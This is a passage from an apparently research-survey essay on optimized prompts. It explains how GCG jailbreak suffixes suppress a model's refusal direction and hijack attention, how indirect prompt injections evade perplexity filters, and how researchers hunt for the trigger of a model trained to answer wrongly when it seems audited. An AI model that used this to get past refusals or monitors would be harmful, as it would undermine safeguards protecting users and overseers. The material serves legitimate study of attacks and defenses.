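If the tokens in an optimized string carry meaning, a model might be able to use that meaning for tasks the string wasn't optimized for. Duan, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), using strings that models could translate back into ordinary text. They shuffled the words of a passage, inserted exclamation marks, and used a GCG-based search to maximize the probability that Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B would reconstruct the original.

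They then asked models ordinary questions about the scrambled passages. One set of passages contained facts about invented companies and other entities, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. The other contained 100 fairly simple arithmetic problems. Five models not used in the search also answered the questions.

| Passage | Invented facts: search models | Invented facts: other models | Arithmetic: search models | Arithmetic: other models |
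|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 98% | 74% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 48% | 54% | 16% | 27% |
| Optimized | 90% | 80% | 31% | 54% |

The optimized passages still looked like gibberish, but models correctly answered far more questions about them than about the shuffled ones. GPT-4o, for example, scored 88% on the invented facts and 53% on the arithmetic. The search had therefore made the information easier for models to use, and much of the benefit carried over to other models.

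Duan and colleagues also found that deleting words from the original passage usually changed a model's internal state more than deleting the added tokens did. As the model read a question about a scrambled passage, its internal state moved closer to its state for the natural version. They conclude that models filter out noise, pick out keywords and use the question to infer how the words belong together.

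This is good evidence that a string can look like gibberish and still convey a precise meaning to a model. It is weaker evidence about strings that GCG builds from an arbitrary starting string, because Duan and colleagues gave the search the original words. When they started without those words and prevented the search from choosing them, the results were much worse.

### Different routes to similar replies

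An earlier study supports a different interpretation, in which models process optimized prompts differently from human-written ones. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared human-written prompts with AutoPrompt's for recalling facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. They used two versions of the open language model OPT, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For the continent task, AutoPrompt's search placed "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" between the place name and the answer. Across all the tasks, the larger model answered correctly 46.1% of the time with optimized prompts, compared with 28.8% with human-written ones.

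Human and optimized prompts activated different sets of neurons. Kervadec and colleagues measured the overlap between these sets on a scale from 0 to 100, and found overlaps of 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind but only 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. These ranges also include prompts made of optimized vectors that don't correspond to any token. The overlap between human and optimized prompts tended to be higher in the larger model, so the gap might be even smaller in modern models.

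They also looked for neurons that were typical of each kind of prompt and strongly influenced the reply. The neurons typical of human prompts responded mostly to well-formed words, while those typical of AutoPrompt prompts responded more to code terms, symbols and word fragments. However, only four neurons in each model met the criteria for AutoPrompt, which is very little evidence for a separate pathway.

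Low overlap alone doesn't show that a model uses a different mechanism. A prompt full of punctuation will activate neurons that respond to punctuation, even if a keyword elsewhere in the prompt produces the answer. Adding irrelevant symbols to human prompts and measuring how much the overlap falls would be a useful control.

Melamed and colleagues also found a difference, but their results cast doubt on its importance. They trained probes to distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones using a few of the model's activation values at the last token, and the probes were highly accurate. Oddly, similar probes did little better than chance at distinguishing natural prompts from randomly generated ones, so it is unclear what the probes detect.

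When Melamed and colleagues zeroed the activations that best distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones, the model's predictions changed, but in most layers they changed about as much for natural prompts as for optimized ones. The activations that identify an optimized prompt may therefore not be the ones that make it work.

They also converted each layer's activations into next-token predictions. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for an evil twin and its original started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. Some convergence is unavoidable because the search selects for similar replies, but it could have happened at any layer.

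The two interpretations are compatible. A model can extract meaningful keywords from a string and still process it differently from a sentence, since the string also contains symbols, fragments and words in an unusual order. Training matters under either interpretation. When Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on untrained copies of the larger OPT model, the prompts almost never produced a correct answer. Optimized prompts rely on connections a model learned in training, even if it didn't learn them for this purpose.

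### Images that take an unusual path

Interpretability researchers usually want to know how a model responds to ordinary inputs, so unusual processing is a bigger problem for them than for an attacker. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for such processing in Inception-V1, an image classifier. They optimized images for the final units, each of which represents one class, and compared the network's activations on these images with those on real photographs.

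On this scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a synthetic cat image were therefore about as similar to those for a real cat photograph as the activations for a photograph of an airplane or a pizza would be.

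Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images don't explain how networks process natural images. Some difference is expected in the earliest layers because synthetic images lack natural textures and backgrounds. The difference also continued into layers that researchers associate with parts of objects, which is more worrying. But the test covered only the final units of one network, and an image with a low score may still help researchers form a hypothesis.

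They also proved that knowing a neuron's highest and lowest activations, and the inputs that produce them, isn't always enough to tell whether another input's activation will be closer to the top or the bottom. The proof covers neural networks in general and even some much simpler functions. The "example" neuron illustrates the difficulty, because seeing the prompts that activate it most wouldn't let anyone predict the unrelated prompts that activate it moderately.

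None of these studies runs an equivalent layer-by-layer test on activation maximizers for text. Evil twins show a similar pattern, with activations becoming more alike toward the end of the network. But an evil twin imitates a specific request, whereas an activation maximizer has no natural counterpart to match. Researchers could instead compare a maximizer with the dataset examples that most strongly activate the same neuron.

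### How much the two kinds of string have in common

Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that make "dog" the next token, using the same model and algorithm as in their work on neurons, so their results help link the two cases. One successful prompt was "canine not running is shown by 1. >The". It contains the keyword "canine" and ends in a word that can easily come before "dog". For the target "grand", the best prompts ended in "speaks during its", which could lead to "grand opening". Like the reply prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues analyzed, these strings combine a related word, a suitable ending and other tokens whose purpose is unclear.

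The prompts for the "example" neuron also have recognizable triggers. A reply prompt must end with a token that leads into the reply, but an activation maximizer only has to activate its target at the position where the search measures it, so the important tokens can be elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues found that the activation of a neuron in layer 17 depended more on earlier parts of the prompt.

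None of these studies analyzes both kinds of string on the same model with the same method. The closest comparison is on Pythia-12B, for which Rakotonirina and colleagues analyzed 129 reply prompts. They could shorten 86% of them, and deleted an average of 2.9 tokens out of ten. Thompson and colleagues used twelve-token prompts, rewarded fluency and replaced tokens instead of deleting them, so these results don't show whether activation maximizers contain more or fewer unneeded tokens than reply prompts. Most of the reply prompts also had harmless targets, whereas an adversarial suffix may need additional tokens to overcome the model's refusal.

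## Where reply targets and feature targets differ

An adversarial suffix either works or fails, whereas a search for an activation maximizer has no obvious end. If a model always writes the most likely next token, it will produce a target opening as soon as each of the opening's tokens is more likely than every alternative. A probability above one half guarantees this, so the search can stop once every target token has a surprise below 0.69 nats. Raising the probabilities further wouldn't change the opening. GCG still maximizes a number, but the attacker only needs to cross a threshold. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025), for example, used a classifier to grade each reply from 0 to 1 and counted grades of 0.65 or more as successes.

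A neuron or SAE latent has no such threshold. Cardoso and colleagues divide a prompt's activation by the highest activation in the reference dataset. This ratio shows how well a search has done, but not whether a better prompt exists.

This difference may affect how much a person can learn from the string. For the "for example" neuron, only activations above about 5 were a good sign of a relevant phrase. A search that stopped at 4 could therefore return a string unrelated to examples, but a search for the maximum has to find a real trigger. Cardoso and colleagues also expect interference between latents mainly at lower activations. If an attack is like a search that stops early, its strings should be harder to interpret than activation maximizers, even if both are equally unreadable.

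### One site, many routes

Cardoso and colleagues argue that feature searches need a fluency constraint less than attacks do, because an attack can succeed through several mechanisms, such as suppressing the model's tendency to refuse or drawing its attention away from the request. They consider a feature target specific by construction, since it is defined by the exact place in the model that has to respond.

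This is true of the place but not of how the model gets there. Ignoring some details that vary between SAEs, a latent's activation is

activation = w · h + b, or zero if that is negative

where h is the layer's activations, w is the latent's direction and b is a constant. The target constrains only one combination of the numbers in h. In a layer with 5,120 dimensions, the activations can still vary in 5,119 others, and many different prompts can produce the same value of w · h. The "for example" neuron responds to "ejemplo" and "exmaple" as well as to the English phrase, so even its real triggers reach it from different tokens.

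In the worst case, the optimized input may have nothing to do with a unit's normal role. Geirhos and colleagues added circuits to image networks so that optimized images showed arbitrary patterns, unrelated to how the networks behaved on natural images. They designed these circuits to deceive, so the result shows that such a mismatch is possible, not that it is typical. But they also found unusual processing on the way to a fixed target in an unmodified network.

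SAE latents can respond to small changes in wording too. In one example from *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), replacing "sales" with "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised its "concept overlap" with an unrelated headline, "Legendary double for El Guerrouj", from 27.1% to 61.3%. Other attacks in the paper switched off two latents with recognizable meanings in Gemma 2 9B. Switching off a selective latent is probably easier than strongly activating it, because most text leaves it inactive.

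Targeting a specific latent guarantees that the finished string activates it, which a jailbreak attack can't guarantee for any particular latent. However, the string may not activate the latent the way ordinary text does.

### A feature target inside the attack

Attacks may also be more specific than the argument suggests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated a direction from a chat model's activations:

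refusal direction = mean activations on harmful requests − mean activations on harmless requests

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examined a direction linked to refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction from a model's activations sharply reduced refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

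The researchers then examined one adversarial suffix that worked on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction both for the requests alone and for those with random suffixes. The adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests.

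Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew mostly on the request. With the adversarial suffix present, they drew more on the suffix and contributed much less to the refusal direction.

GCG's target specifies only the words of the reply, but the search found a string that reduced the model's activation along a particular internal direction. The reply target was therefore partly a hidden feature target. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes from only one suffix and one small model, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They note that an earlier study found little effect of adversarial suffixes on a model's representation of harmfulness.

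A larger study supports the link. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model, for four chat models. They tested whether the suffixes also worked on requests for which GCG had not optimized them. For each pair of a request and a suffix, they measured

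push = (activations without the suffix · refusal direction) − (activations with the suffix · refusal direction)

They also measured how far the suffix moved the activations in all other directions, and how strongly the request aligned with the refusal direction to begin with. A regression on 990,000 pairs per model then estimated how each factor was related to success:

| Model | Effect of the push | Effect of movement in other directions | Variance explained by the measured factors |
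|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

Each effect is the change in the log-odds of success when a factor rises by one standard deviation. A rise of that size in the push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 (e^3.05) for Qwen and by about 3 for Llama 3.2. The push had a larger effect than movement in other directions for every model, but the measured factors leave most of the variation for Llama 3.2 unexplained.

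Ball and colleagues also added a reward to GCG's target on Llama 3.2 for lowering the model's activation along the refusal direction. The success rate on a set of 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six reward weights, but fell to about 1% at the two highest. Lowering this activation therefore seems to help an attack, but weighting it too heavily makes the attack less successful.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the role of attention with 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B. They focused on the template tokens, the fixed tokens that a chat program inserts between the user's message and the reply. When they blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, the attacks almost always failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to the reply's opening words only occasionally made them fail. The template tokens still mattered when the researchers supplied an agreeable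 opening for the reply, so the suffix did more than produce that opening.

They then calculated how much the suffix contributed to what the last template token received through attention:

suffix's share = (suffix's contribution · total) / (total · total)

The shares of all tokens add up to 1. In the upper half of the layers, GCG's suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including jailbreaks written by people, while the request contributed very little. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to contribute more, with a rank correlation of up to 0.55, depending on the layer. Most of this analysis covers one small model, although the researchers repeated important parts on two others.

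These results weaken the contrast that Cardoso and colleagues draw. Their two example mechanisms, suppressing refusal and drawing attention away from the request, may be parts of the same one. In Arditi and colleagues' analysis, the attention heads that normally promote refusal attend to the suffix instead of the request, and so promote refusal less. An attack could use any mechanism, but GCG's suffixes seem to have much of theirs in common.

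The hidden target still differs from an ordinary feature target because the suffix has to *lower* the activation along the refusal direction. Harmless text of every kind already has a low value there, so a suffix that lowers it need not be about anything in particular, whereas a string that strongly activates a latent for magnets will probably mention magnets or something related. Knowing the hidden target therefore might not make the suffix interpretable.

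### Searching for an audit

Graham and colleagues compared the two kinds of target more directly, using their model that gives wrong answers when it appears to be under audit. Half of its training examples contained a log suggesting an audit, and those examples had a wrong answer in place of the correct one.

Graham and colleagues tested whether EPO had recovered the trigger when its target was the wrong answers. They placed each EPO prompt among three real triggers and asked GPT-4o to pick the odd one out, repeating this ten times with different real triggers. GPT-4o always picked the EPO prompt. They concede that the test may be too strict, since a prompt could hint at an audit and still stand out because of its odd wording.

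The reply target also did little to steer EPO toward an audit, because many unrelated prompts make the model answer wrongly. In this group of experiments, some prompts gave the model a different task, such as "name an alphabet and all the letters". Graham and colleagues suspect that the trigger was especially hard to find both for this reason and because it requires several tokens that fit together.

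As described earlier, EPO was much more successful with a linear probe as its target. Because both searches looked for the same trigger, this result supports the view that an internal target can be more specific than a reply target.

However, the probe was trained on labeled examples of the trigger, which the wrong answers alone didn't provide. This extra information may explain the improvement better than switching the target from the reply to the model's activations. A classifier trained only on the text of the same examples would be a useful control. SAE latents, which *ContextBench* also uses as targets, don't require examples of the trigger, but a researcher still has to know which latent to choose.

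### The right word with the wrong meaning

A search can meet its target without doing what the researcher had in mind. In another *ContextBench* task, EPO rewrites one sentence of a short story to change the word that the model expects at the end. One story begins with a young politician who proposes a healthcare plan, and ends with economic experts who find the plan to be either "rash" or "sound". The target was

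score = logit of "rash" − logit of "sound"

where a logit is the number that a model assigns to a possible next token before converting it into a probability. The original middle sentence described the politician's work with policy researchers. A person might have replaced it with something about a hasty decision, but EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache."

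Shingles is an illness that causes a skin rash. The sentence made "rash" more likely by bringing up the word's medical meaning. That meaning makes no sense as a description of a healthcare plan, but the score depends only on the word, so it can't distinguish between the two meanings.

This kind of wordplay was rare. Graham and colleagues checked the results for 20 stories by hand and found only one or two cases each for EPO and GCG. More often, both methods simply inserted the target word itself, as they did in eight of the 20 stories. EPO could also reverse a sentence's implication with a conjunction. For example, adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system changed the likely ending from "secure" to "vulnerable".

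Attacks can fail in a similar way, and Ben-Tov and colleagues separately count those that produce an agreeable opening but no real compliance.

Shortcuts are not always a problem when the target is a feature. Graham and colleagues point out that if a latent responds to a word regardless of its meaning, a prompt that exploits this reveals something true about the latent. If a latent that researchers had labeled "hasty decisions" responded strongly to the shingles sentence, the label would probably be wrong. The sentence fails in the story task, though, because the researchers already knew which meaning they wanted.

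### Prompts that target a persona

*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* combines the two kinds of search by optimizing prompts for an internal direction to change a model's answers. It tries to reduce three tendencies, which it calls "personas": sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinion even when the opinion is wrong), giving false answers, and preferring short-term rewards.

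The first method, RESGA, calculates a persona direction v in the same way as the refusal direction, by subtracting the mean activations on examples without the persona from those on examples with it. EPO then searches for an eight-token prompt that maximizes

objective = −(h · v) / |h| − λ × cross-entropy of the prompt

where h is the activations at the last token and |h| is their length. The minus sign in front of the first term makes the search move away from the persona. The prompt follows a changing set of questions during the search, so it has to work in more than one context. The second method, SAEGA, builds v from the 20 SAE latents whose activations differ most between the two sets of examples.

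The researchers compared both methods with GCG, which targeted the model's answers directly. The table shows how often the models preferred the sycophantic answer. The ideal is 50%, which means the model leans neither toward the user's opinion nor away from it.

| Model | No prompt | GCG on answers | Random direction | RESGA | SAEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5% | 55.8% | 74.1% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
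| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.0% | 73.5% | 84.6% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.0% | 58.7% | 81.5% | 62.7% | 70.7% |

Across three personas and three models, RESGA produced undesirable answers less often than GCG in eight of nine cases. SAEGA did so in seven and tied in one. Neither beat GCG on sycophancy in Gemma. Prompts optimized for a random direction barely reduced sycophancy, so the choice of direction mattered. Optimizing for an internal target can evidently change behavior more effectively than optimizing for the behavior itself, although here too finding the direction required labeled examples.

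A score of 50% doesn't prove that a model has started to judge each question on its merits, because choosing at random would give the same result. Some prompts, especially RESGA's, contained the letter "B", which made the model more likely to choose "B" whatever the question was. The sycophantic answer was often labeled "(A)", so these prompts could reduce sycophantic answers without making the model consider the question. The researchers attribute this effect to induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model repeat patterns from earlier in the text.

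This is the same kind of failure as the "rash" example, even though the target was an internal direction. If most of the sycophantic examples were labeled "(A)", the direction may partly represent the letter. Randomly swapping the labels, both when calculating the direction and when testing the prompts, would show how much of the improvement depends on the letter.

Other prompts seem to have affected the answers in a more relevant way. SAEGA's prompts against sycophancy made "Yes" and "Agree" less likely and "However" and "But" more likely. Both methods' prompts against short-term thinking raised the probability of words such as "Future" and "Wait".

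Most of the effective prompts were still unreadable. One of SAEGA's prompts for reducing false answers in Llama was "bob Ancat example, Cat theyena". Starting from an ordinary sentence gave more readable results. "I will provide an objective and unbiased evaluation" became "000 I will provide an accurate and detailed", and the rate of undesirable answers fell from 72.3% to 54.2%.

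## Perplexity as a filter on finished strings

GCG's strings are so unlike ordinary text that a program can detect most of them without knowing what they do. Cherepanova and Zou found that such strings are about as surprising as random tokens. A chat service could therefore measure how surprising each incoming message is and hold back any that exceed a threshold. This perplexity filter needs only the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text, whereas the probes that Melamed and colleagues trained to recognize optimized prompts also need the model's activations.

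### Averages and windows

The simplest filter scores the whole prompt:

1. Run the prompt through a language model and record the surprise of each token, given all the tokens before it.
2. Average these surprises.
3. Flag the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

A windowed filter starts the same way, but splits the list of surprises into chunks of, say, ten tokens and averages each chunk separately. It flags the prompt if any chunk's average exceeds the threshold.

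whole-prompt score = average surprise of all tokens

windowed score = highest average surprise of any chunk

Suppose a request for help with a vegetable garden ends in ten strange tokens. Each strange token has a surprise of 11 nats and, for simplicity, each ordinary token has a surprise of 3 nats. The threshold is 4.5 nats for the whole prompt and 6.5 nats for a chunk.

| Request | Whole-prompt score | Windowed score |
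|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary tokens | 3.0, passes | 3.0, passes |
| 20 ordinary tokens and the odd string | 5.7, flagged | 11.0, flagged |
| 200 ordinary tokens | 3.0, passes | 3.0, passes |
| 200 ordinary tokens and the odd string | 3.4, passes | 11.0, flagged |

In the long request, the odd string raises the average by less than 0.4 nats, and real prompts vary by more than that. The windowed filter still flags the request because one chunk consists entirely of odd tokens. If the string had straddled two chunks, with five tokens in each, both would have averaged 7 nats and exceeded the threshold. A string much shorter than the window gets diluted, as it does in a long prompt, so the window length matters.

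The threshold for chunks has to be higher because perplexity varies more among short passages than long ones. A long prompt also has more chunks that might exceed the threshold by chance. If each ordinary chunk had an independent 1% chance of exceeding it, the filter would flag 18% of ordinary prompts with 20 chunks. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* applies detection to individual tokens, using both their probabilities and their context.

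### Detection and false alarms

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both filters on 20-token GCG suffixes in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), soon after Zou and colleagues published the attack. The filters used the probabilities of five chat models with about 7 billion parameters each.

The whole-prompt threshold was the highest score of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, before suffixes were added. The windowed threshold was the highest score of any ten-token chunk in those requests. By design, both filters therefore let through every AdvBench request that had no suffix. A perplexity filter detects odd text, so the model itself still has to refuse harmful requests in plain English.

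The two filters caught every prompt with an added suffix, except for 1% that the whole-prompt filter missed when it was based on ChatGLM. To measure false alarms, Jain and colleagues ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for testing chat models.

| Scoring model | Ordinary instructions flagged, whole prompt | Ordinary instructions flagged, windowed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
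| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The instructions were the same in every row, so the differences come from the scoring models and their thresholds. Each threshold depended only on the most surprising request or chunk in AdvBench, and a more varied collection might have given a higher threshold and fewer false alarms. The gap between natural prompts and GCG's strings is wide enough that a somewhat higher threshold might have reduced detection only slightly.

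Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject about one in ten ordinary requests. They suggest that a service could instead treat a flagged prompt with caution, for example by having another model paraphrase it first. A paraphrase usually keeps the meaning of an ordinary request but loses the exact tokens that a suffix depends on.

False alarms were also the main problem in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023). Requests with adversarial suffixes had extremely high perplexity under GPT-2, but some ordinary prompts scored high too. A classifier that used both a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens resolved the false alarms.

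Length helps partly because, as the garden example shows, the same odd string changes the score of a short prompt much more than that of a long one. Short ordinary prompts also tend to score higher than long ones, because a model has little context for predicting the first few tokens. A single threshold can therefore be too strict for short prompts and too lenient for long ones, but a classifier that also takes length as an input can adjust for this.

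An attacker who knows about the filter can try to lower the string's perplexity. Jain and colleagues tested this by adding a perplexity term to GCG's objective, but the search couldn't both lower perplexity and keep the attack effective. The attack's success rate soon fell below that of the same requests without any suffix. At one setting, almost all the strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack was roughly as ineffective as using no suffix.

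This doesn't show that strings satisfying both goals are rare, since the search might have failed to find them. Jain and colleagues say the filters succeed largely because the available search methods for text are weak, and they warn that better ones could change the result. They are cautious because simple optimizers usually get past such defenses easily in attacks on image models.

### Readable attacks and odd-looking ordinary text

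The filters' main weakness is attacks written in ordinary language. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of a perplexity filter and other defenses. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as an email it has to summarize. The filter scored the email rather than the user's request.

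Shi and colleagues first set the filter's false-alarm rate on harmless emails, then measured how many attacks it detected. Against the Beam Search attack, which produces unreadable strings, it detected 75% on Gemini 1.5 Flash without false alarms and 68% on Gemini 1.5 Pro with false alarms on 1% of emails. It detected 90% of the strings optimized on the smaller model Gemma 2 and then used on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with false alarms on about 0.6% of emails. A 20-token window worked best of the lengths they compared, detecting 81% of attacks without false alarms and about 90% with false alarms on 0.5% of emails.

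These detection rates are lower than the near-perfect rates Jain and colleagues reported, but the false-alarm rates are much lower too. The attacks and the surrounding texts also differed, so the lower detection rates aren't evidence that filters had become less effective against GCG.

The filter did little to stop two attacks that write natural language. In tests on Gemini 2.0 with the false-alarm rate set to 1%, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues explain that the readable attacks cause no significant spikes in perplexity, so a windowed filter has nothing to detect.

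They also consider a 1% false-alarm rate high. Suppose a service receives a million ordinary emails and 100 that contain unreadable attacks. A filter that detects 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary emails would flag 90 attacks and 10,000 ordinary emails. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged emails would be an attack, even though the filter was built to catch this kind of string.

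Shi and colleagues note that some ordinary text, such as code, web addresses and mathematics, can also have high perplexity. A reader may have no way to predict an identifier in a web address or a variable name in a program. Shi and colleagues conclude that a single threshold or window length may not suit every topic.

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested a perplexity filter against jailbreaks that rely on meaning instead of strange tokens. It predicted that their perplexity would overlap with that of ordinary prompts or be lower. The filter flagged no prompts for high perplexity across 3,000 records at five thresholds, and all 346 successful jailbreaks in those records passed. A separate rule based on token ratios removed another 803 prompts, but none of these had a perplexity above the threshold either. The audit attributes the failure to using the filter against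 the wrong kind of attack, since the filter's designers had already acknowledged that it doesn't work on prompts written by people.

Perplexity thresholds also don't transfer reliably from one scoring model to another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that perplexity values from different language models aren't comparable. The models learned from different texts, and their tokenizers may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, which changes the per-token average even if both models assign the whole sentence the same probability. The paper instead measures perplexity with an n-gram model, which predicts text from short sequences of neighboring tokens.

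### A filter with no attacker

An attacker may need fluent text to get past a perplexity filter, and researchers searching for activation maximizers use the same calculation to decide which finished strings to accept as results. Cardoso and colleagues argue that perplexity filters have no analogue in the researchers' search. They are right only in the sense that nobody screens the prompts researchers run through a model to study one of its latents.

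Thompson and colleagues set such a rule for ordinary text, with a limit of 6 nats, or a perplexity of about 400. For *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues compared search methods by the strongest prompt each one found with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats, or a perplexity between 20 and about 8,100. They chose these bounds to match human writing.

Graham and colleagues want fluent prompts even though they have no filter to pass, because they are looking for inputs that could make a model misbehave after its release, and fluent inputs are more likely to occur then. They also expect fluent prompts to reveal more about how the model works and to represent more general patterns. An acceptance rule therefore makes more sense for a researcher studying what a feature does in normal use than for one looking for everything that can activate it.

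ADAPT, the method from Cardoso and colleagues, has an optional threshold for its fluency penalty. Prompts below the threshold incur no penalty, and those above it are penalized in proportion to the excess. This changes the search itself, whereas an acceptance rule only discards some of the search's output.

The rule in *ContextBench* has a lower bound because repetitive text scores as fluent. With only an upper bound, a prompt that repeats one word could count as better natural language than a real sentence. Graham and colleagues add that cross-entropy also favors generic sentences. A chat service has less need for a lower bound because dull or repetitive messages are usually harmless, but a researcher could mistake a repetitive prompt for evidence that a feature responds to natural text.

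### How the rule changes a comparison

An acceptance rule can change which search method looks better. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency and found that GCG beat EPO on most latents. When Graham and colleagues counted only prompts between 3 and 9 nats, EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents. Both groups studied Gemma 2 2B, but they chose different latents and configured the searches differently, so the acceptance rule probably explains only part of the reversal.

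*ContextBench* also shows how often text from different sources fell within the bounds. The table covers prompts for 102 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and replacement sentences for short stories. The corpus examples are real texts that strongly activate the latents.

| Source | Prompts for latents within 3–9 nats | Story sentences within 3–9 nats |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 95% |
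| Corpus examples | 79% | – |
| EPO | 90% | 40% |
| GCG | 41% | 0% |

The bounds are meant to select human-like text, and they work for the stories. They accept all 67 human-written sentences and nearly all of GPT-4o's, and reject all of GCG's and most of EPO's. For the latents, however, they reject about a fifth of the real corpus texts and more than half of GPT-4o's prompts, but only a tenth of EPO's.

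The published counts don't separate texts that were too surprising from those that were too predictable, but the lower bound probably caused many of the rejections. If the cross-entropy of the twelve-token slices that Thompson and colleagues took from the Pile followed a bell curve, about 26% would fall below 3 nats and almost none would exceed 9. The exact share would differ for Gemma and for texts of other lengths. Still, 3 nats is quite close to the average for ordinary text and 9 nats is far above it, so the filter rejects predictable text more readily than odd text.

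The rule may also exclude some of GPT-4o's best prompts. Its prompts averaged 68% of the highest activation in the corpus when Graham and colleagues counted all of them, but 45% when they counted only those within the bounds. So the rejected prompts must have included many of the stronger ones.

### Genuine triggers that fail the test

A false alarm in a chat service inconveniences a user, but in interpretability it removes evidence about the feature, and the loss is greatest for features that respond to unusual text. The latents in *ContextBench* include some that respond to programming syntax, Python class definitions, opening curly brackets, emojis, Danish or German. A model that has seen little text in a language or script will predict it poorly, so an ordinary sentence may exceed the upper bound. Code could exceed the upper bound because programmers' invented names are hard to predict,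 or fall below the lower bound because standard phrases are easy to predict.

One kind of latent on the list responds to repetition. Prompts that strongly activate such a latent are likely to be repetitive, so their cross-entropy may be below 3 nats. The lower bound would then remove the prompts that show what the latent does.

Misspellings cause a similar problem at the upper end. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three examples scored with GPT-2:

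| Sentence | Perplexity | Cross-entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 | 4.92 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 | 5.47 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 | 6.95 |

Replacing "good" with "bad" adds only about half a nat, even though it reverses the meaning. One extra letter adds two nats without changing the meaning, and under a limit of 6 nats, that typo alone would get the sentence rejected. The sentence is very short, so the same typo would matter less in a longer text.

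Such a limit can reject informative prompts, as Thompson and colleagues' "example" neuron shows. Of the 14 prompts listed for it, the seven with the highest activations are also the only ones with a cross-entropy above 6 nats. They include "For exampl," and the prompt that ends in "ejemplo". An upper bound of 9 nats would reject only the prompt with the Spanish word. Some link between high activation and high cross-entropy is unavoidable, because EPO keeps a more surprising prompt only if its activation is higher. But several of the seven contain recognizable triggers, so a researcher who applied the limit strictly would miss the neuron's response to some misspellings and to Spanish.

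A prompt can fail the filter because of text other than the trigger. The prompt with "ejemplo" also contains fragments such as "Enlishley reported alterations", and the same word might pass in a normal Spanish sentence. Looking at each token's surprise would help a researcher tell an odd trigger from odd filler. But a windowed filter would be a poor acceptance rule because it rejects a prompt for a single odd passage, which may be the trigger if the feature responds to misspellings.

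A fairer rule could set a separate bound for each feature, based on the cross-entropy of the real texts that activate it. A prompt for a Python latent would then have to resemble code rather than prose. The rule would still reject triggers more unusual than anything in the corpus, which are among the main things researchers hope to find by optimizing prompts instead of searching a dataset.

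## Adding a readability constraint to the search

An acceptance rule can only choose among prompts that a search has already found, and plain GCG finds few fluent ones. Researchers who want fluent prompts therefore usually subtract a penalty for surprising text from the search objective. EPO's objective, described earlier, is f(t) − λ × C(t), the activation of the prompt t minus λ times its mean cross-entropy. The weight λ sets how much activation the search will give up to make the prompt one nat per token less surprising. At λ = 2, a swap that raises the activation by 1 improves the objective only if it adds less than half a nat to the mean cross-entropy, which is less than 6 nats in total for a twelve-token prompt.

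### Eight weights at once

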